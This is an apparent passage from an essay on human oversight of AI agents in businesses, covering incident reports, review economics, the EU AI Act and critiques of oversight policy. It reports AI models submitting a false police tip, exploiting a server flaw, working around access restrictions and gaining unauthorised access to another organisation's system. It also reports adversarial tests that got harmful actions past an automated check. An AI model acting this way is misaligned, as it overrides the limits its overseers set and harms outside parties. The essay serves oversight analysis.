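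Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after it was submitted, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable", even though the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

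Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report covers four kinds of behaviour, including exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. It says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

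The company took longer to discover a more serious incident. In January 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, which used an AI agent, missed the relevant records, and staff identified them only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 working years. The wider search found no other cases as severe.

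If an AI developer with detailed logs takes months to find such mistakes, a firm with fewer records could easily take longer. The manager who deployed the agent may receive a bonus before the firm finds them.

### What firms can do

Researchers have tested some remedies for poor oversight, but others remain proposals that seem sensible.

The easiest safeguard is to give an agent a neutral label, such as "invoice matching software" instead of "Alex". This is a reasonable precaution, but it probably won't help most firms much, because in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, labelling an agent as an employee seemed to weaken checking only in firms that already list agents on their organisational charts.

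A firm could also give each agent a named owner, who answers for its mistakes and can switch it off. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI agents. Accountability had mixed effects in the flight simulations, so an owner may not read memos more carefully than other reviewers. The owner might be more useful as the person who hears about problems and controls the agent's settings. The role would take time away from other work, and an owner with 50 agents may not know what most of them are doing.

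Limits on permissions and spending work even when nobody is paying attention. If Anthropic had technically prevented its test model from submitting forms, the gap in its instructions wouldn't have mattered. Limits are especially useful against repeated errors. The invoice firm handles 100,000 invoices a year, or about 400 each working day. A fault that affected all of them for ten days would cost $800,000. If the agent had to stop each day until someone had checked 20 invoices, even a reviewer who noticed the fault in only 13.6% of them would have about a 95% chance of finding it on the first day. This assumes that the reviewer has a fresh chance of noticing the fault in each invoice, which wouldn't be true of a fault that this reviewer never notices.

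Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a drawback of one such limit, a sandbox, which isolates an agent so that it can't do damage elsewhere. Sandboxes are safe but take a lot of maintenance, since someone has to configure each new thing the agent needs to do. Limits can also be so strict that people turn them off. There are strong engineering reasons for permission limits, but it would take a trial to show how much money they save in real firms.

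There are more test results for automated checks like the one in Claude Code. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried to get harmful actions past Anthropic's check, which missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after improvements. The attacks were artificial, so neither figure is the miss rate in normal use. An AI that checks another AI may also share its blind spots, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

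Firms can make good use of limited human attention by concentrating review on the actions where errors could cost most. Suppose errors on the largest tenth of invoices cost $1,550 each and errors on the rest cost $50, so that the average is still $200. A $2 review that catches 60% of errors prevents an average of about $65 in losses on a large invoice but only $2.10 on a small one. Reviewing only the large invoices costs the firm an average of $8.19 per invoice, almost the same as the $8.10 for reviewing every invoice, and requires a tenth as many reviews. If the reviewers then had time for a $5 check that caught 80% of errors on the large invoices, the average cost would fall to $6.32.

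The 80% is an assumption. The testers did worse after 50 requests, which suggests that people might catch more if they had fewer decisions to make, but the study didn't test this. The firm also has to recognise which actions are costly. For example, changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, but it can send every later payment to the wrong account.

Firms can also make approval slower on purpose. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that added friction affects how much people rely on AI, as does letting them choose which parts of a multi-step task to delegate. In tests described by Wheeler and colleagues, designs that force people to think before accepting an AI's answer reduced overreliance but made the systems less convenient. In a firm, too much inconvenience could lead employees to avoid the checks. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted Anthropic's automated check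 because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permissions altogether.

A firm can test whether any of this works by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers catch. About 92 planted errors would be enough to estimate a catch rate of around 60% to within ten percentage points. The invoice firm would spend $184 on these reviews, plus the time to prepare the errors and make sure none becomes a real payment. The errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, because reviewers will catch absurd mistakes more often. Anthropic's experiment shows that the method can reveal weak review, but not that it makes reviewers more careful.

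The results would help a firm decide when to give an agent more authority. For example, an agent could begin by drafting approval memos, and schedule small payments only after it had passed a large enough test. Claude Code's users already give it more authority over time, but seemingly because they have become used to it. Someone who approves nearly everything learns little about how often the agent is wrong. Basing authority on test results is still mainly a proposal, and it has drawbacks. A good agent does less work than it could while the firm waits for results, and the firm has to test again after a major update.

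### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The rules would probably cover an agent that rejects job applications but not one that matches invoices.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it, with some exceptions, such as certain police uses. Requiring separate confirmation is sensible because a second reviewer adds little when the two rely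 on each other.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisations must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum may be too short. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and by then an organisation that kept logs for only six months could have deleted the evidence.

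These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, published on July 24, 2026, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring. The law firm VdA gives August 2, 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products.

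Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch. Warnings about automation bias had mixed results in the flight simulators, so awareness of the bias may not help much. A firm could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and still have a review process that misses most errors.

### Can oversight rules protect bad systems?

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that these policies can do harm. Green examined 41 of them and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. The policies can then legitimise flawed systems. An agency may adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected, on the assumption that a person will correct its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

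The invoice firm could make the same mistake. A manager who would never use a 93% reliable AI without review might use it with a reviewer. If the reviewer caught errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, the firm would pay about $14.60 an invoice, far more than the clerk costs.

Green would still allow human oversight of algorithms, but he proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the decision. Agencies could gather some of the evidence that oversight works by planting errors and checking whether overseers catch them.

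This criticism applies less to the AI Act than it would to a law that relied on human oversight alone, because the Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Without any duty of oversight, some firms might give nobody the authority to stop a failing system.

Green was writing about governments. Firms may have more reason to check how well their reviewers perform, since they bear the losses from many mistakes themselves. A firm loses money when an agent makes a wrong payment, but when an agent wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, the applicant bears most of the loss and the firm will probably never find out.
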